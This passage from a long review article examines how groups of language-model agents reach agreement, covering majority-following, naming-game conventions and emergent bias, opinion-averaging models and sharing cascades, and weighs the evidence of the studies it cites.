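De Marzo and colleagues measured β at each group size and found that, for most of the language models, it tended to fall once groups were large enough. The Curie-Weiss model doesn't predict this, because β is an input to it and doesn't depend on the number of atoms. The decline is an observation about how language models respond to longer lists. Someone who measured β among 20 agents and used it for 200 would have overestimated the larger group's ability to agree.

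Larger groups therefore have more difficulty agreeing, for two reasons. The threshold (ln N)/2 rises with N, which follows from the model, and β falls, which was found by measurement. The critical group size is the N at which β equals the threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, so the study gives only a lower bound on its critical size.

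The time groups take to agree tests the model because β comes from individual choices, not from these times. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the time rose steeply as groups approached their critical sizes, as the model predicts. For GPT-4 Turbo, it rose slowly up to 1,000 agents, in line with a Curie-Weiss model with β = 3.75. But the model's time to agreement grows with the logarithm of N for any β above the threshold, so the slow rise shows that β was above the threshold without confirming that it was 3.75.

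The averages also come from few runs. Most group sizes had five, but GPT-4 Turbo had three at 500 agents and one at 1,000. The single run shows only that agreement is possible at that size. Only the predicted quantity was new in this test, because the language models, the prompt and the range of group sizes were the same as those used to measure β.

The law also fails for some models and prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow the curve, and its agents tended to go against small majorities. For Llama 3 70B, two of five rewordings of the prompt produced a very different response that tanh describes poorly, and one rewording had a milder effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that one measured number is enough to predict how a whole group running a given model will behave, but on the study's own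 evidence that number holds for only one prompt and one group size.

To relate critical size to ability, the preprint plots it against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and fits an exponential curve. The published abstract is more cautious, saying only that critical size "grows rapidly" with capability. The curve rests on at most eight language models, because Claude 3 Opus was too expensive to include in the size measurements and the fit omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The points also scatter widely. For example, the GPT-4o version tested is a month newer than the GPT-4 Turbo version, yet its critical size is less than a tenth as large. Estimating a new model's critical size from its benchmark score would add this uncertainty to that of the threshold. A researcher could avoid the added uncertainty by measuring β directly.

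### Newer models and a disputed cause

The newest language model in the study dates from June 2024. Itkin has since given the same prompt to six models, some of them newer. At every group size, β was too high to measure for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, because the agents always picked the majority. β stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model, and fell as the group grew for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

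Itkin instead defines the critical size as the N at which β falls to 1, where even a partial majority disappears. The two definitions give very different critical sizes.

| Language model | Unanimity becomes impractical, β = (ln N)/2 (De Marzo and colleagues) | Majority disappears, β = 1 (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3 on the left, 3.3 on the right) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
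| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek chat | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit |

Whether DeepSeek has a group-size limit depends on how the limit is defined. With β fixed at 1.9, a majority forms in a group of any size, so Itkin lists no limit. But (ln N)/2 exceeds 1.9 above about 45 agents, where the Curie-Weiss model no longer predicts quick unanimity. Itkin also warns that his method overestimates β in small groups, and he doesn't claim that his estimates match the earlier values.

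In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) later extended the formula to opinions on which language models do have preferences, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a second parameter, the bias h, so an agent's choice depends on β(m + h) instead of βm. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the extended formula fitted almost every combination well.

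The decline of β with group size is less general. Itkin saw no decline in three of his six models, so whether β falls depends on the language model.

The cause of the decline is uncertain, but De Marzo and colleagues conclude that it comes from the social wording of the prompt and not from miscounting long lists. They tested counting by asking models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. Even with 501 letters and a nearly even split, the models were right between 72 and 93 per cent of the time, and most did about as well as with 51 letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not reach consensus in a group of 50, did better at 501 letters than GPT-4 Turbo.

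Itkin instead attributes the decline to the step of turning the list into a count. When he added the tally of opinions to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared. But when he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance didn't decline with length either, which suggests that it could read the list. Both findings would make sense if the model counts when asked to count and otherwise estimates from an overall impression of the list, though neither study tested that directly. Because one extra sentence in the prompt removed GPT-4o's critical size, the limit depends on both the model and the prompt.

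Itkin's data also give reason to doubt the formula. He reports that agents faced with a three-to-one majority always joined it, whatever the group size, and that only their response to narrow majorities weakened. With β = 1, the tanh formula would have them join a three-to-one majority just 73 per cent of the time. If the strong response persists where β approaches 1, a single parameter can't describe how agents respond to both large and narrow majorities. Such a group might struggle to leave an even split but easily stay united, and a forecast based on β alone would miss its ability to stay united.

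### The naming game

In the majority-following experiments, the prompt grows with the group, so the agent's response can change too. The naming game avoids this because its prompt doesn't grow with the group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a fixed list without seeing the partner's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described the agent's last five encounters and its score over them. It described the game as between two players and never mentioned a population.

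Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter. Groups using three of the four language models did so by round 15, where a round has as many encounters as the group has agents. Groups using Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached consensus, in a similar number of rounds.

Ashery and colleagues compared the groups with the minimal naming game, a much older model that involves no language models. Each simulated agent keeps a list of words (here, letters), and a speaker says one of them at random. If the hearer knows the word, both discard all their other words; if not, the hearer adds it to its list. Run under the same constraints, this model reproduced how the rate of successful matches rose over time, but not which conventions tended to emerge. In the model, every letter is equally likely to win, whereas some letters won far more often than others among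 the language-model agents.

The agents' first choices did not always explain the winner either. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose between Q and M almost evenly, with 50.8 per cent for M. By their third encounter, 56.3 per cent chose M, because the agents did not treat mirror-image histories alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. Later encounters reinforced this asymmetry until the whole group used M. A test of single agents without any history would have missed this bias.

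How fast a group agrees also depends on the language model, and comparisons with the classical naming game depend on which version of the game is used as the baseline. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a median of 2,076 encounters to consensus for the classical game. Every language model that converged was faster, by a factor of 2 to 28.

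### From 1,365 memories to any group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the fixed form of the prompt to study groups far too large to run directly. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 states, including those with empty or partly filled memories. For each state, they recorded the probability that the language model assigns to each word. The resulting table, which they call a policy, replaces the language model in simulations. They built tables for four models and eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman".

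They also derived a mean-field theory for an infinitely large group. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term removes agents from state k as they add a new encounter to their memories. The double sum adds the agents that arrive in state k, weighting each kind of meeting by how often it happens. All the probabilities come from the table, so the theory has no parameter fitted to group results. It is also deterministic, so a given starting point leads to exactly one outcome.

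In most cases that outcome is consensus. Flint and colleagues tested whether each consensus is stable by calculating whether a small disturbance to it would die out or grow. Only one consensus is stable for many word pairs, but for others both are, and the group's starting point determines which one it reaches. They call the word that large groups settle on the "strong" word and the other the "weak" word.

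Finite groups depart from the theory because chance can lead them to settle on the weak word. As a simplified example, suppose that after a few encounters the share of agents leaning towards the strong word averages 50 per cent across runs, and that the weak word wins only if this share is below 45 per cent. With N agents, the share has a standard deviation of 50/√N percentage points. For 24 agents that is about ten points, and the weak word wins in 31 per cent of runs. It wins in 16 per cent with 100 agents, in 2 per cent with 400, and in fewer than one run in a million with 2,500. If the threshold were 49.5 per cent, the same probabilities would require 100 times as many agents.

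The simulations largely followed this pattern. With the GPT-4o policy and the words "White" and "African", the group settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Scaling the ten-agent result by the square-root rule would give about 97 per cent at 100. An operator who applied the infinite-group theory to ten agents would predict the wrong word in more than a quarter of runs.

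Above a certain group size, every run that reached consensus chose the strong word. That size ranged from two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short"/"tall" to around 10,000 for the Qwen model with "Black"/"White", so no single number of agents counts as "large". With two Llama pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", runs increasingly failed to reach consensus as groups grew. The theory explains this for "less"/"more", where neither consensus is stable.

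Even above the threshold, the certainty depends on how the group starts. The simulated agents start with empty memories. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that where both conventions are stable, large groups starting from the same conditions never reach the weak convention, but it remains an equilibrium. A large group that already used the weak convention could therefore keep it.

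### A preference that reverses at six agents

When choosing between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent with no history prefers "straight". According to Flint and colleagues, simulated groups of fewer than six agents keep that preference, but groups of six or more settle on "gay" more often. A researcher who extrapolated from groups of two to five would have predicted the wrong winner for every larger group, and running more small groups would only have increased their confidence in that prediction.

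The reversal occurs because group size changes the relative strength of two influences. In a very small group, the first few choices fill most of the memories, so the word the agents initially preferred often wins. In a larger group, many encounters pass before any word dominates, so the outcome depends on how agents respond to mixed histories, and those responses favour "gay". In the 2025 preprint's stability calculations for Llama, consensus on "gay" is stable and consensus on "straight" is unstable. The minimal naming game could not have predicted the reversal because, even with a built-in preference for one word, it only amplifies that preference.

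The preprint tested how well policy tables stand in for the language models themselves. For one model and word pair, with memories of three encounters, it compared the table with 1,000 generated answers in each of 64 states. Four states differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. It then ran live groups for three combinations of model and words, and the outcomes closely matched the simulations at several group sizes.

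That second check is the actual validation, because it compares simulated groups with real ones. Agreement between the simulations and the mean-field theory is weaker support. Both use the same table, so their agreement shows only that the mathematics is a good approximation in large groups. The live checks included the reversing pair, but with only 20 runs at each size. When the two words are about equally likely, the standard error is 11 percentage points for 20 runs and 1.6 for the 1,000 simulated runs. The evidence that groups can overturn the preference is therefore stronger than the evidence that this begins at exactly six agents.

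The results also differ between language models. Single agents had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" with all four models, but groups of 24 settled on "her" with Qwen and Phi-4 and on "his" with GPT-4o and Llama. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications to their choices, bias still emerged and grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether reversals occur in that setting.

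### What carries over to a larger group

In the naming game, a researcher can apply the single-agent measurement to any group size because nothing in the prompt depends on N. The group's outcome still has to be simulated or calculated again for each size. In the majority-following experiments, even the single-agent measurement may not carry over to other sizes. But a researcher can still avoid running large groups by sending one agent a list of 999 invented opinions and counting its answers. Collecting a few hundred replies at each of several majorities would take fewer calls than one ten-round run of 1,000 agents, which takes up to 10,000.

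A threshold expressed as a percentage may not hold at another group size. Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had already agreed on a name and added committed agents, which always used the rival name. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the language model and the name. The 2 per cent figure comes from a group of 48, where it is a single agent. In a group of 4,800, the same share would be 96 agents, but they might not have the same effect, because the chance fluctuations that help a lone agent in a small group shrink as the group grows.

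Physicists use a standard method called finite-size scaling to relate small systems to large ones. They measure how a quantity changes with system size and compare the rate with theory. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) applied this method to agents on a square grid, where each agent sees only its four neighbours. One quantity it measured was the susceptibility, which is how easily the group's average opinion shifts. In the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet on a grid, doubling the grid's side multiplies the peak susceptibility by about 3.4. Three language models gave growth rates that were close to the Ising rate but statistically incompatible with it, and that differed from one another. Researchers therefore need to measure the scaling even when agents seem to behave like a magnet. Other networks add the problem that agents have different numbers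 of contacts, which may affect how they respond.

All of these groups consisted of copies of one language model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed stronger and weaker models in naming games across seven model families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to how strongly each model tends to repeat the majority name in its memory, but leaves open whether that tendency can be measured outside the group and used to predict the winning convention before the agents interact.

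## Opinion-averaging models: telling influence from shared bias

In the majority-following and naming-game experiments, each agent picks one option from a list. Many opinions are matters of degree, and researchers model these by having agents average one another's views. Such models attribute agreement to influence, but agents built on the same language model could also agree because each would have moved toward the same opinion on its own. An averaging model may therefore fit a converging group even if its members had no effect on one another.

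### Averaging, with and without an anchor

Morris DeGroot published the simplest rule in 1974. In each round, every agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose agents A, B and C form a line, so that A and C each see only B, and B sees both. Each agent gives half the weight to its own opinion and divides the rest equally among the agents it sees. Their opinions start at 80, 20 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A moves to 50, the midpoint of 80 and 20. B moves to 40 and C to 30.

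Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back to the initial opinion in 1990:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − s) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + s x_i(0)

The parameter s is the agent's stubbornness. If s is 0.2, A's next opinion is 80 per cent of the DeGroot value of 50 plus 20 per cent of its starting opinion of 80, which makes 56.

| Round | A, B and C under DeGroot | A, B and C under Friedkin-Johnsen, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
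| 0 | 80, 20, 40 | 80, 20, 40 |
| 1 | 50, 40, 30 | 56, 36, 32 |
| 2 | 45, 40, 35 | 52.8, 36, 35.2 |
| 3 | 42.5, 40, 37.5 | 51.5, 36, 36.5 |
| Eventually | 40, 40, 40 | 50.7, 36, 37.3 |

Stubborn agents like these never fully agree, but agents following the DeGroot rule do. Anyone who knows the weights can forecast which opinion they will settle on and how fast. That opinion is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by how central each agent is. Here B counts for half and the others for a quarter each, so the group ends at 40, although the plain average of the starting opinions is 47.

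How fast disagreement fades depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Each round multiplies the slowest-fading disagreement by λ₂. In this example λ₂ is 0.5, so the gap between A and C halves each round, from 40 to 20, 10 and 5. In general, this disagreement takes ln 2 / (−ln λ₂) rounds to halve.

### The right speed and the wrong destination

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested both forecasts in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. Groups of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own previous opinion and its neighbours' opinions, so the researchers could make the forecasts without fitting any parameters. A separate language model scored every message from "against" to "for", and the researchers rescaled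 the scores from 0 to 1.

The forecast of speed held up. Disagreement fell roughly exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely followed the formula across 110 experiments.

The DeGroot rule predicted the final opinion poorly, with a root mean squared error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into "for", "neutral" and "against", the rule was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

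Those errors don't show whether the starting opinions mattered, because the groups hardly differed at the start. Each agent's initial stance was random, so the average over 20 agents was nearly always close to the middle of the scale. Better evidence comes from 150 runs on Bitcoin and veganism that began with a large majority on one side. In those runs, the outcome depended more on the topic than on where the group began. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started in favour could also end up against it. On veganism, the agents leaned towards "for".

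A user could therefore rely on the DeGroot rule in this setting to decide how many rounds of discussion to pay for, but not to predict what the agents will conclude.

A small change to the rule would produce both results. Suppose that in each round every agent averages as before, then moves a fraction q of the way towards an opinion b that all the agents share. Each round then multiplies disagreement by (1 − q)λ₂ and the weight of the starting opinions by 1 − q. If λ₂ is 0.8 and q is 0.03, disagreement halves in 2.7 rounds instead of 3.1, which an experimenter could easily miss. But after 80 rounds the starting opinions count for only 9 per cent of the result, and b for the other 91.

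### Agreement without influence

Shared bias can produce agreement without any influence. Suppose A, B and C never read one another, and each moves halfway from its current opinion to 40 every round. Their opinions go from 80, 20 and 40 to 60, 30 and 40, and then to 50, 35 and 40. Their disagreement halves every round and they all converge to 40, as they did under the DeGroot rule. Starting C at 80 instead of 40 distinguishes influence from shared bias, because the group would then converge to 50 under the DeGroot rule but still to 40 if the agents were independent.

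This problem also affects the speed result. In a fully connected group of 20 agents that each keep 80 per cent of their own opinion, the DeGroot rule predicts that disagreement will halve in 2.9 rounds. If the agents ignored one another and each moved 20 per cent of the way towards the same opinion every round, disagreement would halve in 3.1 rounds. The two cases are much easier to distinguish on a sparse network. On a ring, the DeGroot rule predicts a halving time of at least 70 rounds, while independent agents would still need only 3.1. Yazici and colleagues found that groups with more connections did converge faster, which is evidence that the agents responded to their neighbours.

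De Nobili measured the two effects separately in the grid experiments described earlier. He recorded how often an agent gave each answer for every combination of neighbours' answers, then fitted one number for the pull of the neighbours and another for the agent's own preference. The preference was much stronger than the pull in all three small language models. At the lowest (least random) temperature setting, Llama 3.1 8B had a preference of about 2.8 and a pull of about 0.35 per neighbour. With those values, an agent still gives its preferred answer 94 per cent of the time when all four neighbours give the other answer.

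Phi4-mini shows how a matching pattern can mislead. Its exponent was 1.75 ± 0.13, consistent with the value of 1.75 for the Ising model of a magnet, but its agents hardly responded to their neighbours, and De Nobili regards the match as a coincidence. Despite this match, De Nobili's abstract describes the growth rates of all three models as incompatible with the Ising model.

He concludes that when bias dominates, agreement among many copies of a language model is no better evidence than repeated answers from one copy. He adds that agreement is meaningful evidence when influence dominates. That claim is more doubtful, because agents that copy one another don't supply independent evidence either.

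Bias can also take more than one form. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, each in a normal and a negated version. An agent that leans towards one side of a topic should accept one version and reject the other, while an agent that tends to agree with anything should accept both. In all six language models tested, the lean towards one side explained more of the variation in opinion shifts than any other single factor, including the other agent's opinion.

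Brockers and colleagues also changed the bias directly by training copies of Mixtral on messages expressing particular views about climate change. The opinion the agents drifted towards shifted in the direction of those views. This is better evidence that the bias term describes something in the language model than a good fit is.

### What a no-interaction baseline has to remove

The obvious baseline for influence is a group whose members don't interact. Forbidding messages is not enough to create one, as *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) shows. Wang placed 81 agents on a grid, each with one of three roles and six neighbours. The goal was for no agent to share a role with a neighbour. The agents had no memory and sent no messages, but each prompt listed the neighbours' current roles. The agents could also use a tool that picked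 a role at random, with weights they chose.

An agent in this task can get stuck with one conflict when every other role would give it more, and it can escape only by temporarily accepting extra conflicts. Wang first put single agents in this position. Claude Opus 5.5 left it after a weighted random draw in 21 of 96 queries, while three other models did so four times in 4,688. A simple simulation using such single-agent rates gave Claude a 94 per cent chance of removing all conflicts within 40 rounds, and the other models at most 8 per cent. In the real groups, Claude's agents removed all conflicts at round 22 from one starting arrangement and at round 34 from another. The other models' agents still had 17 to 22 conflicts at round 40.

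Shared bias can't explain this order. For every query, Wang shuffled the letters that stood for the roles, which cancels any preference for a letter. The task also requires neighbours to take different roles, so agents that all preferred the same role would have created conflicts.

In a second task, twelve agents moved in both directions along three lanes. They sorted themselves into one-way lanes in five of eight runs, but the lanes' directions varied between runs. A fixed preference for one arrangement would not explain that variation.

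The agents ordered themselves without exchanging messages, but they still interacted, because each saw what its neighbours had done. A no-interaction baseline therefore has to remove that information as well as the messages. An experimenter could delete the neighbours' states from the prompt, although the shorter prompt might change the answers. They could instead keep the prompt's format and fill in states recorded in an unrelated run. The agents would then react to plausible neighbours, but their actions could not affect what they saw next.

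A single agent's opinion is a worse baseline, because interaction can amplify or reverse the preference agents show when alone, as it did in the naming games of Flint and colleagues.

### Which components earn their place

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) compared eight models built from different combinations of the DeGroot rule, stubbornness, a shared bias, and homophily, which here means giving more weight to agents with similar opinions. Two of the models had no influence between agents. The data came from groups of 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, which discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control on random networks. Probine and colleagues fitted each model to some runs and tested it on others that began with different distributions of opinion.

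Only the shared bias clearly improved the forecasts. Adding it reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent, but made little difference to the error in the predicted spread of opinions. Stubbornness had almost no effect. Homophily changed the error by a few per cent at most, and made no measurable difference once the model included bias.

The data also barely determined the strength of homophily. Its fitted value ranged from 0 to 75, the upper limit of the search, but the error varied by only about one per cent over that whole range in the cases Probine and colleagues plotted. A reader who saw only the value of 75 might conclude that Llama agents discussing vaccines listen almost exclusively to like-minded agents, which the evidence does not support.

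Surprisingly, the models without influence had the lowest error for several combinations of language model and topic. In the best fits, neighbours still had some weight, from 0.004 for Llama on gun control to 0.17 for Qwen on vaccines. The weight on the shared bias was between 0.17 and 0.37.

The neighbours' weight has little effect on where the group ends up, even where it is nearly as large as the bias weight. If agents have no stubbornness, the equation's only resting point has every agent at the shared opinion b. Neighbours affect how the agents approach b but can't keep them away from it. The experiments of Yazici and colleagues show the same division between speed and destination.

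Probine and colleagues then replaced the common neighbour weight with a separate weight for each edge. In the two cases they report for the model with stubbornness and bias, this reduced the error on the fitting data by 3 to 4 per cent, but the extra weights were mostly fitting noise. On new runs, the error in the average opinion fell by 7 per cent for Gemma on vaccines and rose by 24 per cent for Llama on climate change.

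The test set was small, with eight starting configurations for each combination of language model and topic. The bias term may also combine several causes. Probine and colleagues mention the prompts, the language model's training and how opinions were scored. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests another cause, having found that each language model distorts opinions in its own way when it puts them into words. In groups that follow the DeGroot rule, lopsided distortions accumulate over the rounds into a confident but wrong consensus, even if every agent averages faithfully. Agents anchored to their initial opinions drifted much less.

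Other studies report that the classical rules fit well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of five DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot rule almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents followed it least closely. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to rounds 0 to 7 of a discussion and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. The predictions explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and task.

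That test used new rounds but the same group, question and network, and Abedini and colleagues don't compare the forecasts with a simpler rule. If most agents had stopped changing their minds by round 7, a forecast of no change would have scored well too. The groups also included an attacker instructed to keep defending a wrong answer, so at least one agent was stubborn by design. The results are therefore compatible with Probine and colleagues' finding that stubbornness adds little in ordinary groups.

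### Changing one neighbour's opinion

What an agent sees can be very different from what changes its mind, and *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) builds this distinction into its definition of influence. Experimenters can measure the difference by changing what the agent sees. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) showed an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that number while keeping everything else the same, and recorded the agent's new opinion each time. The slope of the agent's opinion against the neighbour's is the "coupling gain". A gain of 0 means the agent ignores the neighbour, and a gain of 1 means it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

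The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. So if the neighbour's opinion rises from 20 to 80, a DeepSeek agent's opinion rises by about 26 points and a Claude agent's by 9. A constant bias doesn't change the gain, because it shifts all of an agent's answers by the same amount.

However, the slope doesn't show that the influence is social, because the agents may have been reacting to a number in the prompt and not to another agent's view. When Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, the gain hardly changed, going from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude.

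Yang also proposes a validity check for whole groups. The experimenter starts groups at different average opinions and plots each group's final average against its starting average. If the agents average each other's opinions, the slope is close to 1 and the group's average doesn't shift. If they all return to the language model's own opinion, the slope is close to 0.

On four debatable claims, including ones about remote work and nuclear power, groups of agents running any of four language models stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting average. On "the Earth is flat", Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended, on average, about 46 points below where they started, while Gemini groups hardly moved. So whether agreement came from averaging depended on both the claim and the language model.

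Agreement at zero could be an artefact, because opinions can't fall below the bottom of the scale. Yang therefore also used questions with answers inside the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth covered by water (about 71%). Groups of Qwen agents converged on the same answer whether they started low or high. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages, even when those were wrong.

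Yang's results on debatable claims appear to contradict those of Yazici and colleagues, whose groups drifted towards an opinion that depended on the topic. The two studies used different language models and prompts, and Yang's groups ran for only a few rounds. With the 3 per cent pull in the earlier example, the slope would still be 0.89 after four rounds, but only 0.09 after 80. Neither study tested whether the number of rounds explains the different results.

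The coupling gain also did not predict how larger groups would behave. Yang ran discussions in which six agents exchanged written arguments, and separately measured how much a single agent changed its opinion when it faced a group arguing in text.

| Language model | Coupling gain with one neighbour | Pull of a group arguing in text | Final spread of opinions in groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
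| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The language models that responded least to one neighbour were the ones whose groups agreed, so a forecast based on the coupling gain would have ranked the groups in the wrong order. The group measurement separated them correctly. Across 16 language models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70, so it accounted for about half the variation in spread. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception, because its agents yielded to a group when tested singly but did not converge in discussion.

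Under averaging models such as DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen, an agent that moves towards one neighbour should move at least as far towards several who agree. A DeepSeek agent had a gain of 0.27 when one neighbour made a written argument, but barely moved when a group did. Across 15 language models, the two measurements were negatively related, but this could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07), so Yang treats the evidence against averaging as suggestive.

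### Parameters that change with the question

Even when an averaging rule fits every discussion, its parameters may not carry over from one to the next. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had five agents answer multiple-choice questions over five rounds and fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to the agents' stated probabilities. The rule fit closely, but each agent's fitted stubbornness and influence varied greatly from question to question. Averaging these parameters over past questions could therefore lead to a wrong prediction about which agent will prevail on the next one.

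Some of that variation may be noise. With five agents who all see one another, the full rule has 25 free parameters, and a discussion that settles quickly provides little information about them. But the variation wasn't all random, because agents that were more confident than the others at the start tended to gain more influence. Bause and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge, for each agent separately, whether it would become the most influential in its group. The classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time, but with five agents, always answering "no" would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Its inputs included the probability each agent had given to the correct answer, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance.

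The agents also consistently reached consensus, which the Friedkin-Johnsen rule allows only under special conditions, such as little or no stubbornness. To forecast a new discussion, a modeller would have to estimate the rule's parameters from the agents' opening answers alone. Bause and colleagues report how well the rule fits completed discussions, but not how well it would predict a new one with parameters estimated this way.

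## Sharing cascades on networks: what must be measured in a single agent

Sharing a post is a yes-or-no decision that an agent usually doesn't reverse, whereas an agent in an averaging model can keep changing its opinion. Each share shows the post to more agents, so a few initial sharers may start a cascade through most of the network, or they may reach only their own contacts. Some agents on a network also see many more others than the rest do, unlike agents in the fully connected groups where De Marzo and colleagues measured majority-following. To forecast a cascade, a modeller has to know whether this unevenness changes how agents respond.

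### Fractions, counts and thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each person has a threshold and joins in once enough others have acted. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave such thresholds to agents on a random network. He defined the threshold as a fraction of an agent's contacts rather than a number, reasoning that any one signal matters less to someone who receives many. If the threshold is 25 per cent, a single sharing contact is enough for an agent with up to four contacts, but not for one with five. Watts called agents that need only one sharing contact "vulnerable", and showed that a tiny seed can start a very large cascade only if vulnerable agents form a connected cluster across much of the network.

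Some evidence from people supports using fractions. In *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) recorded the fraction of each Skype user's contacts who had already bought credit when that user first bought it. The distribution of these fractions was the same however many contacts the users had. For a language-model agent, an experimenter can set both the number of contacts and the number of sharers in the prompt.

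### Two in ten is not twenty in a hundred

Baumann and Starnini did this with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They prompt the agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, show it a post, and tell it that m of the k peers it follows support the post. The agent then answers yes or no to resharing it. The four posts are one-sentence political opinions, two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights. If the model repeatedly declines to take a position, the program picks yes or no at random.

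The response function f(m, k) is the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. It was measured with 200 queries for each combination of m and k. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, the agent shared at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had shared, but an agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18. The sharing threshold for these agents is therefore neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of their contacts.

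Other agents may not respond to group size in this way. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), GPT-4o mini agents with private opinions held group discussions, and 55 to 65 per cent of them conformed whether the group had 10 members or 40.

### From single refusals to a final cascade size

Baumann and Starnini then ran full cascades on three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. Two kinds were random networks, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third was a hub network, in which most agents had three to five contacts but a few had dozens, up to a maximum of 155 across all the hub networks. Randomly chosen seed agents shared the post first. In each round, the program queried every agent whose number of sharing contacts had risen since its last decision, and it stopped when a round produced no new sharers. For each combination of post and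 network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions, except for one combination with nine fractions.

An agent can refuse after one contact shares and accept after the next, so f(m, k) is not the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have. It has not shared only if it refused every time. The probability that it has shared is therefore 1 minus the product of the refusal probabilities:

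F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose every agent has five contacts, and shares with probability 0.05 when one contact has shared, 0.5 when two have, 0.9 when three have and 1 after that. The probability that an agent declines both of the first two times is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so F, the probability that it has shared by the time two contacts have, is 0.525. For one, three and four contacts, F is 0.05, 0.95 and 1. The result would be the same if each agent drew a random threshold at the start, with a 5 per cent chance of needing one sharing contact, a 47.5 per cent chance of needing two, and so on. This is why the order in which agents decide doesn't affect the final size of the cascade.

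To get from F to that final size, Baumann and Starnini used a mean-field theory that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007). Let s be the seed fraction and q the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

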